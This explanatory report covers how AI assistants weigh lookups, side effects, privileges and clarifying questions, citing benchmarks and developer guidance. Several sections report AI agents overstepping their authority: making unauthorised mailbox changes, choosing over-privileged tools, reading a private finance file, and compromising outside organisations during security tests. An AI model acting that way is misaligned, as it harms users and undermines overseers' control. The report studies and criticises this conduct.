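Looking something up can change it. Most mail programs read messages from a server using a protocol called IMAP. When software fetches a message's text with the ordinary command, the server marks the message as read on all the user's devices, as *Fetch, store and search* explains. A variant called PEEK returns the same text without changing the mark. If an assistant checks Priya's latest email with the ordinary command, a user who keeps messages unread as reminders to reply loses that reminder. Mozilla's mail program Thunderbird once had a bug that marked messages as read even when users had switched that option off, and the person who reported it called it data loss.

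A side effect is a change in the world that the assistant causes and that isn't part of what the user asked for. Even a request that only reads information can have one. An older version of the HTTP standard, quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, defines certain requests as "safe" because they only ask for information. Under that version, a safe request may still fill a server's log or charge an advertiser for a click, and the software making the request isn't accountable for effects it didn't ask for. That is fair to a browser, which can't know what a server will do, but an assistant has less of an excuse for running up charges when the tool's description gives a price of $2 per query.

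Lookups differ in what they leave behind.

| What remains | Examples | What the assistant can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | A calendar query, a message fetched with PEEK | Nothing needed, though a server may log the request |
| Something reversible | A message marked as read, files left by a test run | Restore the earlier state |
| Something permanent | A read receipt, a paid query, a security alert after a login | Decide beforehand whether the answer is worth it |

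Reversible changes are harmless only if somebody reverses them. To restore the unread marks, the assistant has to know which messages were unread before it started. If it marks everything it opened as unread, it will mislabel messages the user had already read.

Whether an investigation has side effects often depends more on the tool the assistant uses than on the question it is trying to answer. Many marketing emails contain a tiny image stored on the sender's server, and when the image is downloaded, the sender can see that someone has opened the message. An assistant can avoid this by fetching only the text, but if it opens the email in a browser, it may alert the sender and can't undo that.

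### Noticing what a read will change

In the earlier calculations, a free lookup could not have negative value on average, because the assistant could always ignore the result. A lookup can have negative value, however, if doing it removes an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models notice such cases, using short stories with an invented rule about time travel.

In one time-travel story, a dance goes ahead only if a golden dragon head was on the troupe's van on Saturday and the agent sends the troupe to the right gate. The agent can read some records, then travel back once and load the head itself, but it can't change anything it has already read. A photo taken after the van left has a 70% chance of showing the head still in the hall, and if the agent sees it there, it can no longer load it. The agent should therefore read the notice that names the gate but not look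 at the photo, which would cut the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

Thirty of the 60 stories contain a trap like this photo. On those 30, DeepSeek Flash read the trap in 4% of its attempts, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56% and the much older GPT-4o-mini in 72%. Sonnet 5.5 succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 91% for perfect play.

Haiku and Luna could follow the rule, since they almost never attempted the change they needed once a trap had ruled it out, but they didn't apply it before reading. A one-sentence reminder in the instructions removed between a third and a half of the trap reads by Haiku, Luna and Sonnet. A similar reminder under every record worked much better, cutting their trap-read rates to between 1% and 6%, even though it didn't identify the dangerous record. The three models still read the records they needed at least 95% of the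 time, so they weren't simply avoiding records. None of the reminders helped GPT-4o-mini.

These percentages come from a setting with time-travel rules, so they don't predict how often an assistant will send an unwanted read receipt from a real mailbox. The remedy probably does carry over, and it takes little work. A developer can state in each tool's description what using the tool changes, instead of relying on one general warning in the instructions.

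### Attempts to measure impact

Researchers once hoped to cover all side effects with a single formula. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which compares the situations an agent can still bring about after acting with those it could have brought about if it had done nothing. The measure penalizes the agent for every situation it has put out of reach. Breaking a vase brings a penalty because the agent can't restore the vase afterward.

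Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed soon afterwards, uses a set of test goals instead:

penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could achieve goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could do so after doing nothing. For example, if one goal is to edit a certain file, and deleting the file lowers the agent's score on that goal from 0.9 to 0, the penalty for that goal is 0.9. If another goal is to change the computer's settings, and obtaining an administrator's password raises the score from 0.2 to 0.8, that adds a penalty of 0.6. The formula penalizes gains as well as losses, so it discourages an agent from acquiring power it doesn't need.

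Both methods worked in small grid puzzles, where software could calculate what the agent was still able to do, and Turner and others later extended theirs to larger ones. Mail and files are much harder, because nobody can list every state a mailbox might reach and a person has to choose the test goals. A read receipt barely affects what the assistant can do next, but it changes what Priya knows. The formulas also penalise effects the user wants, because even a non-refundable train ticket the user asked for removes options.

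More recent tests of assistants mostly replace the general formula with a list. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and a program checks the agent's changes against that list. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change.

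Ambiguous requests account for many of the unauthorised changes. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. Models had instructions to ask in such cases, yet 38.8% of the time they made a change without asking. Without the ambiguous tasks, the share of successful runs with an unauthorised change falls to 4.1%.

A list is easy to check because nobody has to predict what the agent could do in future, but somebody has to write one for every task. SABench also ignores reads, so an agent could search the whole mailbox and still get a perfect score. Zhang penalises a harmful read by the amount it lowers the best achievable chance of success. This penalty is similar to the older idea of counting lost options. A program can calculate it because each story is small enough to solve exactly.

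### Using the least powerful tool

Developers can also limit side effects by limiting access. The principle of least privilege, which computer scientists formulated in the 1970s, is to use the narrowest access that will do the job. For the question about Priya, an assistant might have one tool that reads the calendar and another that searches the user's whole workspace, including mail and files. Either tool would find the meeting, but a mistake or a prompt injection can do less damage with the calendar tool.

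*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow this principle when nothing forces them to. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare, education and business. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any one of them can complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, but a second call succeeds. A scenario counts against the agent if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

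Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were below 10%. In the scenarios closest to an ordinary lookup, where the powerful tool exposes more data than the task needs, the rate ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.2 at 10.1%.

Errors pushed agents towards the powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the effect by removing the errors. The share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool at some point then fell from 70.4% to 8.1%, and the share for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B fell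 from 87.7% to 6.1%.

Training models to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably teach this restraint. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, it refused far more harmful requests, but its rate of choosing too powerful a tool rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better. Demonstrations followed by rewards for finishing with ordinary tools cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little effect on general ability.

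Parkinson and colleagues tested two simpler methods. One added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 8/10". The other instructed the model to prefer minimal permissions and to retry at the same level after an error. The results for Qwen3.5-397B show why the choice of what to count matters.

| Help given | Used a powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
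|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the problem by ToolPrivBench's own measure, shown in the second column, but mostly they delayed the model's use of a powerful tool. The model tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then turned to a powerful one, although a second attempt at any of the ordinary tools would have worked. The instruction to retry probably made the difference.

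Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem. Without help it hardly ever used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, usually because it tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the failure. If the calendar is briefly unavailable, an assistant should try it again before giving up or searching the mail. An error usually means the lookup never ran, so repeating it makes more sense than repeating a search that ran and found nothing relevant.

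### Permission and authorisation

Least privilege alone can't keep an assistant within its task, because access is nearly always broader than any one task. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) distinguishes technical permission, where the system won't stop an action, from delegation, where somebody assigned the work. An engineer may be able to restart another team's service, but doing so unasked is still a breach. Organisations grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while tasks can change by the hour, so Kanchi considers it unrealistic to fit permissions to every task.

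A user may connect their mail account once and then ask about it hundreds of times. The connection lets the assistant read every message, but a user who asks about Priya's meeting hasn't authorised it to read them all. A task's scope is what the user or developer has authorised for it, including actions, data and spending.

Models can mistake access for permission. Kanchi cites Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure that Claude models had compromised three outside organisations during security tests because they mistakenly believed that everything they could reach was in scope.

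*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents do more than users authorized. It opens with an example in which Emily asks an agent which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions, even though she asked only for suggestions. She has lost nothing important, so a test that checked only for harm would miss the problem.

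The AuthorizationBench benchmark gives each task an "authorisation contract", which consists of the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and one or more specific actions that would exceed the instruction. The test environment doesn't block those actions, but there is always an authorised way to finish. The researchers collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks.

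Each task also contains a trigger, a feature that might lead the agent to do more than it is allowed to. There are 14 kinds of trigger, only two of which involve an attacker. For example, the instruction may be vague about where to stop, or an old instruction may wrongly seem to still apply. Something interesting but irrelevant may be next to the material the agent needs, or the proper method may take more steps than an unauthorised shortcut.

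The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 at low and high effort, each in three different software frameworks. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. By model and effort level, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort. The rate was nearly the same, 19.1%, among runs that completed the task.

Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under malicious ones. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the trigger, they did so in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% under malicious ones. Models may have learned to distrust planted commands but not to be wary of tempting shortcuts. More thinking barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. However, the rate fell by about three percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose by about three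 for Claude Sonnet 5.

An agent can go well beyond what a simple lookup requires. In one run, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at high effort, listed the computer's running programs, searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file there. It continued until it ran out of steps.

Every task in AuthorizationBench contains a temptation, so an ordinary user shouldn't expect one request in five to go wrong. But the test counts only the unauthorised actions listed in the contract, and agents may have taken others.

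### Is read-only access enough?

Read-only access is a sensible default for a request that needs only an answer. It would have prevented Emily's agent from archiving or deleting anything, and a mail server that enforces it can even keep messages from being marked as read.

But read-only access only limits changes to the account, and several of the side effects happen elsewhere. A commercial database charges for a query even if the query changes nothing in it, and downloading the image in a marketing email tells the sender that the email was opened. Read-only access also doesn't limit how much the assistant reads, which matters for privacy. The agent that opened the finance file could have done so with read-only access.

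An assistant can't answer some questions by reading alone. A shop may show the delivery charge only after the customer has put the item in a basket, and an assistant may have to run a program to find out whether it works. A strict read-only rule would block both checks. The assistant could run the program in a temporary copy of the folder and then delete the copy, but it may have no way to get the delivery charge without changing the user's basket. Emptying the basket afterwards could remove things the user had put there, so the assistant should take out only what it added.

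Limits on access should therefore cover how much the assistant can read as well as what it can change. For Priya's meeting, a read-only query for tomorrow's calendar entries stays within both limits. If the assistant also needs her messages and is allowed to read them, it can fetch them with PEEK, without loading remote images.

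## When should the assistant ask the user instead of looking or guessing?

An assistant should ask when only the user knows the missing fact, the answer would change what the assistant does, and a wrong guess would do more harm than the interruption. If a user asks what time they're meeting Priya tomorrow and the calendar shows meetings with two Priyas, the assistant can give both times in one line instead of asking which one they mean.

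### Facts held by the world and by the user

An assistant can look up recorded facts, such as a shop's opening hours, but not which Priya the user had in mind or how much they feel like spending tonight, because those facts aren't recorded anywhere. Anthropic's instruction that Claude should try its tools before asking therefore helps only with facts that exist outside the user's head.

Many requests depend on some facts the assistant can look up and others it must get from the user. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". Past reservations show which restaurant the user means, so asking about it would be a nuisance. The time and number of guests are specific to this booking, so the assistant has to ask for them. The study tested seven agents on 130 such requests, using a simulated iPhone and 3,051 past events from an invented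 person's life. A language model played that person and answered only what the agents asked.

Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven agents, carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a reservation, but got every detail right in only 47.7% of tasks. It asked for 44% of the details that only the user knew, while the other six agents asked for between 11% and 26%. Between 23% and 40% of the agents' questions were unnecessary. With a separate clarification step, agents asked for more of the details they needed and completed more tasks, but a larger share of their questions were unnecessary.

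Records about a user can also mislead. Some tasks in the test involve a user whose habits have changed, such as a traveller who used to book window seats but has recently chosen the aisle. Even Claude Opus 5 got only 76% of the details in the user's history right, so an assistant that relies on past behaviour should say what it inferred.

Asking the user can also fail when the answer depends on a fact the assistant could look up. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) describes an agent that asked which year's data to use. Four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and the agent failed every time. It should have checked which years the site covered before asking.

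Often the assistant doesn't know whether a record exists. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, show how each failed search should change its estimate. Let p be the probability that the records contain the fact, and α the probability that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ ÷ [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

Suppose a user wants to order shoes for their daughter, there is a 60% chance that an old order shows her size, and each search has a 70% chance of finding that order if it exists. The first search has a 42% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 22% chance, and if that also fails, the third has an 8% chance. The assistant should probably ask the user for the size after one or two failures.

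Wang and colleagues count the disruption of interrupting someone separately from the time that person spends answering. They also show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it can continue while it waits. In the shoe example, the assistant could ask for the size and compare prices in the meantime. For searching, their model counts only the computing and tools used. If searching means reading the user's mail, the assistant should also consider the loss of privacy and ask sooner.

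### What DiscoBench shows about searching

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng et al., 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a test of whether search agents notice that they need the user's help. Its 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, take several steps to answer and contain 463 ambiguities in total. The researchers took clear questions and made some details vague. For example, one question originally mentioned a game by the studio Pathea Games that had won a particular bronze prize. The vague version says only that the game won an award, which fits both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. If the agent asks about this, a simulated user names the prize.

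Other questions leave out a date or a ranking standard, and some contain a mistake by the user. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly, and 71.4% when the researchers removed the ambiguities. Reminding ten models to watch for ambiguity raised their average accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

Tao and colleagues then compared what nine models did at 146 ambiguous steps that all of them had reached.

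| What the agent did | Average success |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

Long searches may seem harmful because they happened on steps that were harder from the start. Each model chose how long to search at each step, and it would naturally stop early when one answer stood out and continue when the results conflicted. *PersonaCUABench* reports the same kind of selection for asking. On information tasks, agents asked questions 7.5% of the time when the original request also led to failure, and 2.9% of the time otherwise.

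The difference between short and long searches was also small. For five of the nine models it was less than four percentage points, and for one of those, MiniMax-M2.7, the longer searches did slightly better. Some of the groups contained fewer than 30 steps.

To find out whether searching itself does harm, researchers would have to make agents search for different lengths of time at the same steps. Xie and colleagues came close to this with o4-mini, which became worse at abstaining, or asking what the user meant, as they raised its search limit. Longer searches may therefore do some harm, but DiscoBench can't establish that.

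DiscoBench gives better evidence that extra searching didn't help. In the examples Tao and colleagues print, an ambiguous description usually fits two or three candidates, so a random choice would be right between a third and half of the time. The agents that guessed were right about half the time, however long they had searched. They could look up which games had won awards, but they couldn't find out online which game the user had in mind.

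The 93.4% figure probably overstates how well asking works, because the simulated user always had a clue that settled the answer and gave it in reply to any well-chosen question. A real user who remembers only that the game "won an award" may have nothing to add.

### Which questions are worth asking

Dong and colleagues calculate a question's net value by applying the general formula for the value of information and subtracting a penalty for the user's time and effort. They use a language model for each part of the calculation. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, drafts a few questions, and predicts how the user would answer them in each of those cases. For each predicted answer, it revises the probabilities and works out how good the best action would then be. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, or acts at once if no question has a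 positive one.

The researchers tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight the user would like, and shopping from a request with some details removed. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. In one pair of games, each question carried a penalty of 0.05. In the animal game, the method stopped after eight questions, with the model only 55% confident in its answer, an alpaca. A rule requiring 90% confidence took 17 questions to reach the same correct answer. In the medical game, the 90% rule stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome, while the method stopped after 13 with the correct diagnosis, constipation.

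The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. On the flight task, GPT-4.1 scored as well with about 1.5 questions on average as it did with a fixed four. The method did worse when the penalty for each question was high. In the combined animal and medical game, Gemini scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, though it could have scored 0 by asking nothing. The model's estimates of how much it would learn may have been too high, since its probabilities for diagnoses were not very reliable. The method also applies the same penalty to every question, whereas a real user is likely to mind the tenth more than the first.

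In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask about the facts that matter. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. In each task, a person or a simulated user knows facts that are missing from the request and the records, and optimisation software calculates whether each fact would change the best plan.

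A fact can be important without being worth a question. In one task, a factory mixes sweets from several ingredients. Learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same. The true price of maltose changes the recipe, so the agent should ask about that. Tang and colleagues measure this difference as regret:

regret = min over plans x of max(loss of x without the fact, loss of x with it)

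The loss is 0 for the best plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. If one plan is best whether or not the fact holds, the regret is 0. Regret can also depend on what else the agent knows. In a ride-scheduling task, a 25-minute limit on each ride makes a difference only once the other hidden facts apply.

To check whether agents were choosing their questions well, the researchers added "twins", facts that sound as important as the relevant ones but don't affect the plan. In the ride-scheduling task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline affects the plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't.

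When four models received every fact at the start, their first plans had an average loss of 0.03–0.26, compared with 0.60–0.98 when they had to ask. GPT-6.1 Sol, which did best, learned 52% of the relevant facts and 41% of their irrelevant "twins" before submitting its first plan. On 17 of the larger tasks, it asked about 11 questions each time but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins, so it was not aiming its questions at the facts that mattered to the decision.

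Most everyday requests are much smaller than a nurse roster, and an assistant can often apply the same test by imagining the user's possible replies. If only one café near the user's meeting is open, the assistant needn't ask whether they prefer to sit inside.

### A question first or a quick attempt?

People seem to like being asked good questions. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or a smart lock. Half received a recommendation immediately, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. The group that answered questions felt better understood (5.4 out of 7, against 4.9) and was more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9). Only 17% of that group agreed that the questions took extra effort. They also asked for changes to suit their taste after 11% of recommendations, compared with 19% in the other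 group.

That is reasonable evidence for asking the user about a purchase. But the researchers had screened the questions for usefulness, and each one offered just two options. The study didn't cover factual requests, and someone who wants to know when a shop closes is probably less willing to answer questions first.

A quick attempt can draw out missing information as well as a question can, because the user may correct a wrong answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that compares the estimated value of asking before acting with that of acting now and perhaps being corrected. When simulated users could correct its answers, it often found no benefit in asking first. With Llama-3.1-8B, the total number of questions and corrections fell, whereas every other method the researchers compared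 needed more of them.

Tests with simulated users probably make it look easier to correct an assistant than it is, because real people may give less helpful corrections. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the user in 79 planning sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. A person may just say "no, that's wrong" and leave the assistant to guess again. These participants had learned the facts from notes, though, and people might explain more when the request is their own.

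Raising a model's reasoning effort doesn't reliably improve its judgement about when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher effort. In contrast, Tao and colleagues found that Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro caught more ambiguities at high effort (47.3%) than at medium (37.2%).

Users also differ in how often they want to be asked. *PrefIx* (2026) models some users who want an agent to act without checking and others who want to confirm every action. Agents can follow these preferences when users state them. On *PersonaCUABench* tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review first and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead.

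### When questions lower people's guard

The people who liked being asked also reviewed the recommendations less carefully afterwards. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, each participant saw one correct recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, someone who needed a lock installed within a week might receive a plan with a two-week delivery time. Participants who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, while the other group spent 81.

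Participants were less likely to catch a fault when it concerned something the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of those faulty recommendations compared with 43% when the fault lay elsewhere. Users may assume that a plan has already been checked if it respects their wish to fit the lock themselves, even though it arrives too late. The experiment can't show whether the questions or the more personal recommendations that followed caused this effect.

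It also doesn't show that frequent confirmations train people to approve without reading, as Meta's executives feared when they launched Muse. Each person made only three decisions in a single session, too few to form a habit. The concern is still plausible, and routine confirmations can do more harm than good even when users read every one. Suppose one action in a hundred is wrong, a mistake does 4 units of harm, and an interruption does 0.05. A confirmation that the user always reads prevents 0.04 units of harm on average, which is less than the interruption causes. If habit makes the user miss half the mistakes, it prevents only 0.02.

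Now suppose the mistake would do 100 units of harm, because the assistant might send a private message to the wrong person. Asking for confirmation prevents 1 unit of harm on average, or 0.5 if the user misses half the mistakes, so it is worth the interruption either way. If the assistant confirms only such actions, the user is also less likely to get into the habit of clicking "yes" without checking. To ask less often, the assistant could start by dropping questions the user has already answered. In *PersonaCUABench*, 53% of the 609 questions that agents asked were about a requirement the user had stated, and only 24% were about one they had left out.

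### Answering on a stated assumption

The assistant can often state an assumption instead of asking a question. If a user asks how long it takes to get to the airport, "About 40 minutes by car" gives most people what they need and lets anyone taking the train say so.

Whether this is better than asking depends on how likely the assumption is to be right and what happens if it is wrong:

expected cost of assuming = (1 − p) × [d × C + (1 − d) × H]

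p is the probability that the assumption is right, d is the probability that the user notices if it is wrong, C is the cost of correcting it, and H is the harm if nobody does. The assistant should assume when this total is less than the cost of asking.

Suppose an assistant's assumption is right 90% of the time, and the loss to the user is 0.05 for a question, 0.10 for a correction and 4 for an uncorrected error. If users notice 95% of wrong assumptions, the average loss from assuming is about 0.03, so assuming is better than asking. If they notice only 60%, the average loss is about 0.17, and the assistant should ask. The 60% figure is plausible, since participants in Zheng and colleagues' study accepted 39% of faulty recommendations even when the assistant had asked them nothing. Those recommendations were about 200 words long, with the fault somewhere in the middle of ordinary advice.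 An assistant should therefore put its assumption beside the answer, where the user will see both, instead of in a note at the end.

The user must also be able to recognise the mistake. "Yes, assuming you don't take a blood thinner" is a poor answer to the question about ibuprofen, because the user may not know that one of their tablets is a blood thinner.

A wrong assumption is easiest to fix when the assistant has only written some text, because the user can reply with a word and get a new answer. It is harder to fix once the assistant has acted. If the user says "Tell Priya I'm running late" and has two contacts with that name, a message sent to the wrong one can't really be taken back. The assistant can address a draft to the likelier Priya and show the user her full name before sending it, so that the user can correct a wrong guess in time.

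## What do developers tell their assistants to do, and how could a default be written?

Developers try to control how much an assistant investigates in several ways. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave, and train models to follow it. In their own apps, they add further instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. They also advise other companies on wording these prompts, and Anthropic lets those companies adjust a model's effort setting. Both developers warn that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, so the texts are better evidence of what developers want than of what assistants do.

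### OpenAI's agreed scope

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) required an assistant that acts on its own to stay within a scope it shares with the user. The scope covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (including the time, money, data and access it uses), and when it must stop and ask. The assistant may not exceed the scope even if that seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would substantially improve the result, it should tell the user and ask for approval.

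In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant arranging a business trip to London proposes a budget of $4,000, a deadline of 24 hours and a list of reservations before booking anything. A user asking when a meeting starts wouldn't want to negotiate such terms, but OpenAI also allows a product's design to set the scope. It suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost. For Priya's meeting, the record might permit one tool (the calendar, read-only), 20 seconds and five cents. The user would see this record only if the meeting wasn't in the calendar and the assistant had to ask before opening the mail. OpenAI warns against scopes so narrow that they require confirmation of trivial actions from users, who then may start confirming everything automatically.

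Within the scope, the assistant had to keep its actions in proportion to the goal and minimise side effects. OpenAI's list of side effects includes purchases, sent emails, deleted files, web requests that contain sensitive data, and the tokens a model generates, since generating them may use up the user's time and money. By that definition every investigation has side effects, so even a tenth search for a restaurant's opening hours needs some justification, though much less than a purchase does.

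An assistant often can't tell how a user would trade speed and cost against quality. OpenAI told its assistant to find out when practical, and otherwise to make an assumption that would be acceptable in all the plausible cases. This works well for short requests. If someone asks when a meeting starts, a single calendar query should suit both hurried and cautious users, while few would want a search through a year of mail.

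Extra lookups use more tokens, which can earn a developer more money. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this as a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did this because more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

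In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had moved the control of side effects from "root" level, which nobody can override in a conversation, to "user" level, which applies until somebody explicitly overrides it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

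For short requests, Opus is probably right about users. They could already accept a side effect by including it in the scope, and those who say nothing keep the protection, because only an explicit instruction removes it. Someone who types "just find it, quickly" hasn't agreed to pay for a database query. The change may matter more in apps built by other companies. In the 2025 version, a developer could also override user-level rules, and Mowshowitz found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. A mail app's developer could therefore tell the assistant not to worry about marking messages as read, and the app's users might never see that instruction.

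The new version also covers how a model should use memories, files and tool results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit of using the context against the risk that the information is out of date, misunderstood or wrong for the audience. For example, if a user once mentioned her pregnancy, a message the model drafts to her colleagues must not reveal it. If she asks how the model used her information, it should answer fully and correctly, and that answer could also tell her how much the model read.

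These rules mainly govern what a model does with information it already has. Whether it should open the mailbox depends more on the rules about scope and proportion.

KIberblick also describes an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. Almost anyone would ask in that case. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples as too obvious to teach a model how to make difficult decisions. A bill 15% higher than usual would be a better test, since the assistant could pay it, search the mail for notice of a price rise, or ask.

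### Anthropic's preference for judgement

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation and do harm when a model follows them rigidly. But rules are more predictable, and violations are easier to spot. Askell and colleagues favour rules when mistakes are severe, when a model's judgement may be unreliable, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment.

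By these criteria, an assistant should have a rule about opening private accounts, because a mistake can expose a medical letter, models often read more than they need, and an attacker can plant text that makes searching the mailbox seem useful. The case for a rule is much weaker for an extra web search for opening hours, which does little damage. But models are bad at judging when to stop searching, and Askell and colleagues would count that in favour of a rule too.

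They also worry that a narrow rule can teach a model something broader about itself. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. A model trained to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't help the person might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. A rule that every answer needs two sources could go wrong in a similar way, by teaching the model to look diligent.

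Claude should also interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, while someone who asks Claude to improve an essay's flow probably doesn't want its content changed. Askell and colleagues distinguish the immediate request from the goal behind it. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug, the goal is working code, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them.

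This distinction is useful for lookups, because a broad enough goal can justify almost any investigation. A user who asks when a meeting starts presumably wants to arrive on time, which could be a reason to check the traffic, the venue and the morning's mail. By analogy with the bugs, the assistant should mention a clash with another appointment if it sees one in the calendar, but it shouldn't go looking for problems elsewhere.

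### Claude's system prompt

Willison (2026) writes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic is the only major AI company that publishes the system prompts of its chat apps. He compared the two prompts and found a new section on when to act and when to ask. Under this section, Claude should make a reasonable attempt if a request leaves out only minor details. It should ask at the start only if it can't answer without the missing information, such as when a user mentions an attachment that isn't there. If a tool might supply what is missing, Claude should try the tool before asking. Anthropic's examples are running a search, looking up the user's location and checking a calendar.

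Other instructions in the April 2026 prompt encourage Claude to keep looking. It must search for a suitable tool before telling a user that it has no access to something. Once it starts a task, it should continue until it has a complete answer.

These instructions suit the questions about Priya and the phone, since a tool can supply most of the missing information. They are riskier for the ibuprofen question. If the user has connected their mail, a search might turn up a prescription, so Claude would search the mail before asking which tablets the user takes if it followed the instructions literally. Anthropic adds that using a tool is better than making the user look something up. Most people can name their tablets without looking anything up, so a sensible model could decide to ask first, but the passage Willison quotes doesn't mention privacy.

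The instruction to continue until the answer is complete also doesn't help Claude when a question has no answer. If a user asks who won the 2030 World Cup, Claude needs to recognise that "nobody yet" is a complete response.

A system prompt can make a lookup unnecessary by stating the answer. The prompt for Opus 4.6 stated who the president of the United States was, because the model might otherwise get it wrong. Anthropic removed the statement for Opus 4.7, whose training data was more recent. Such a sentence adds only a few tokens to each conversation, but somebody has to keep it up to date.

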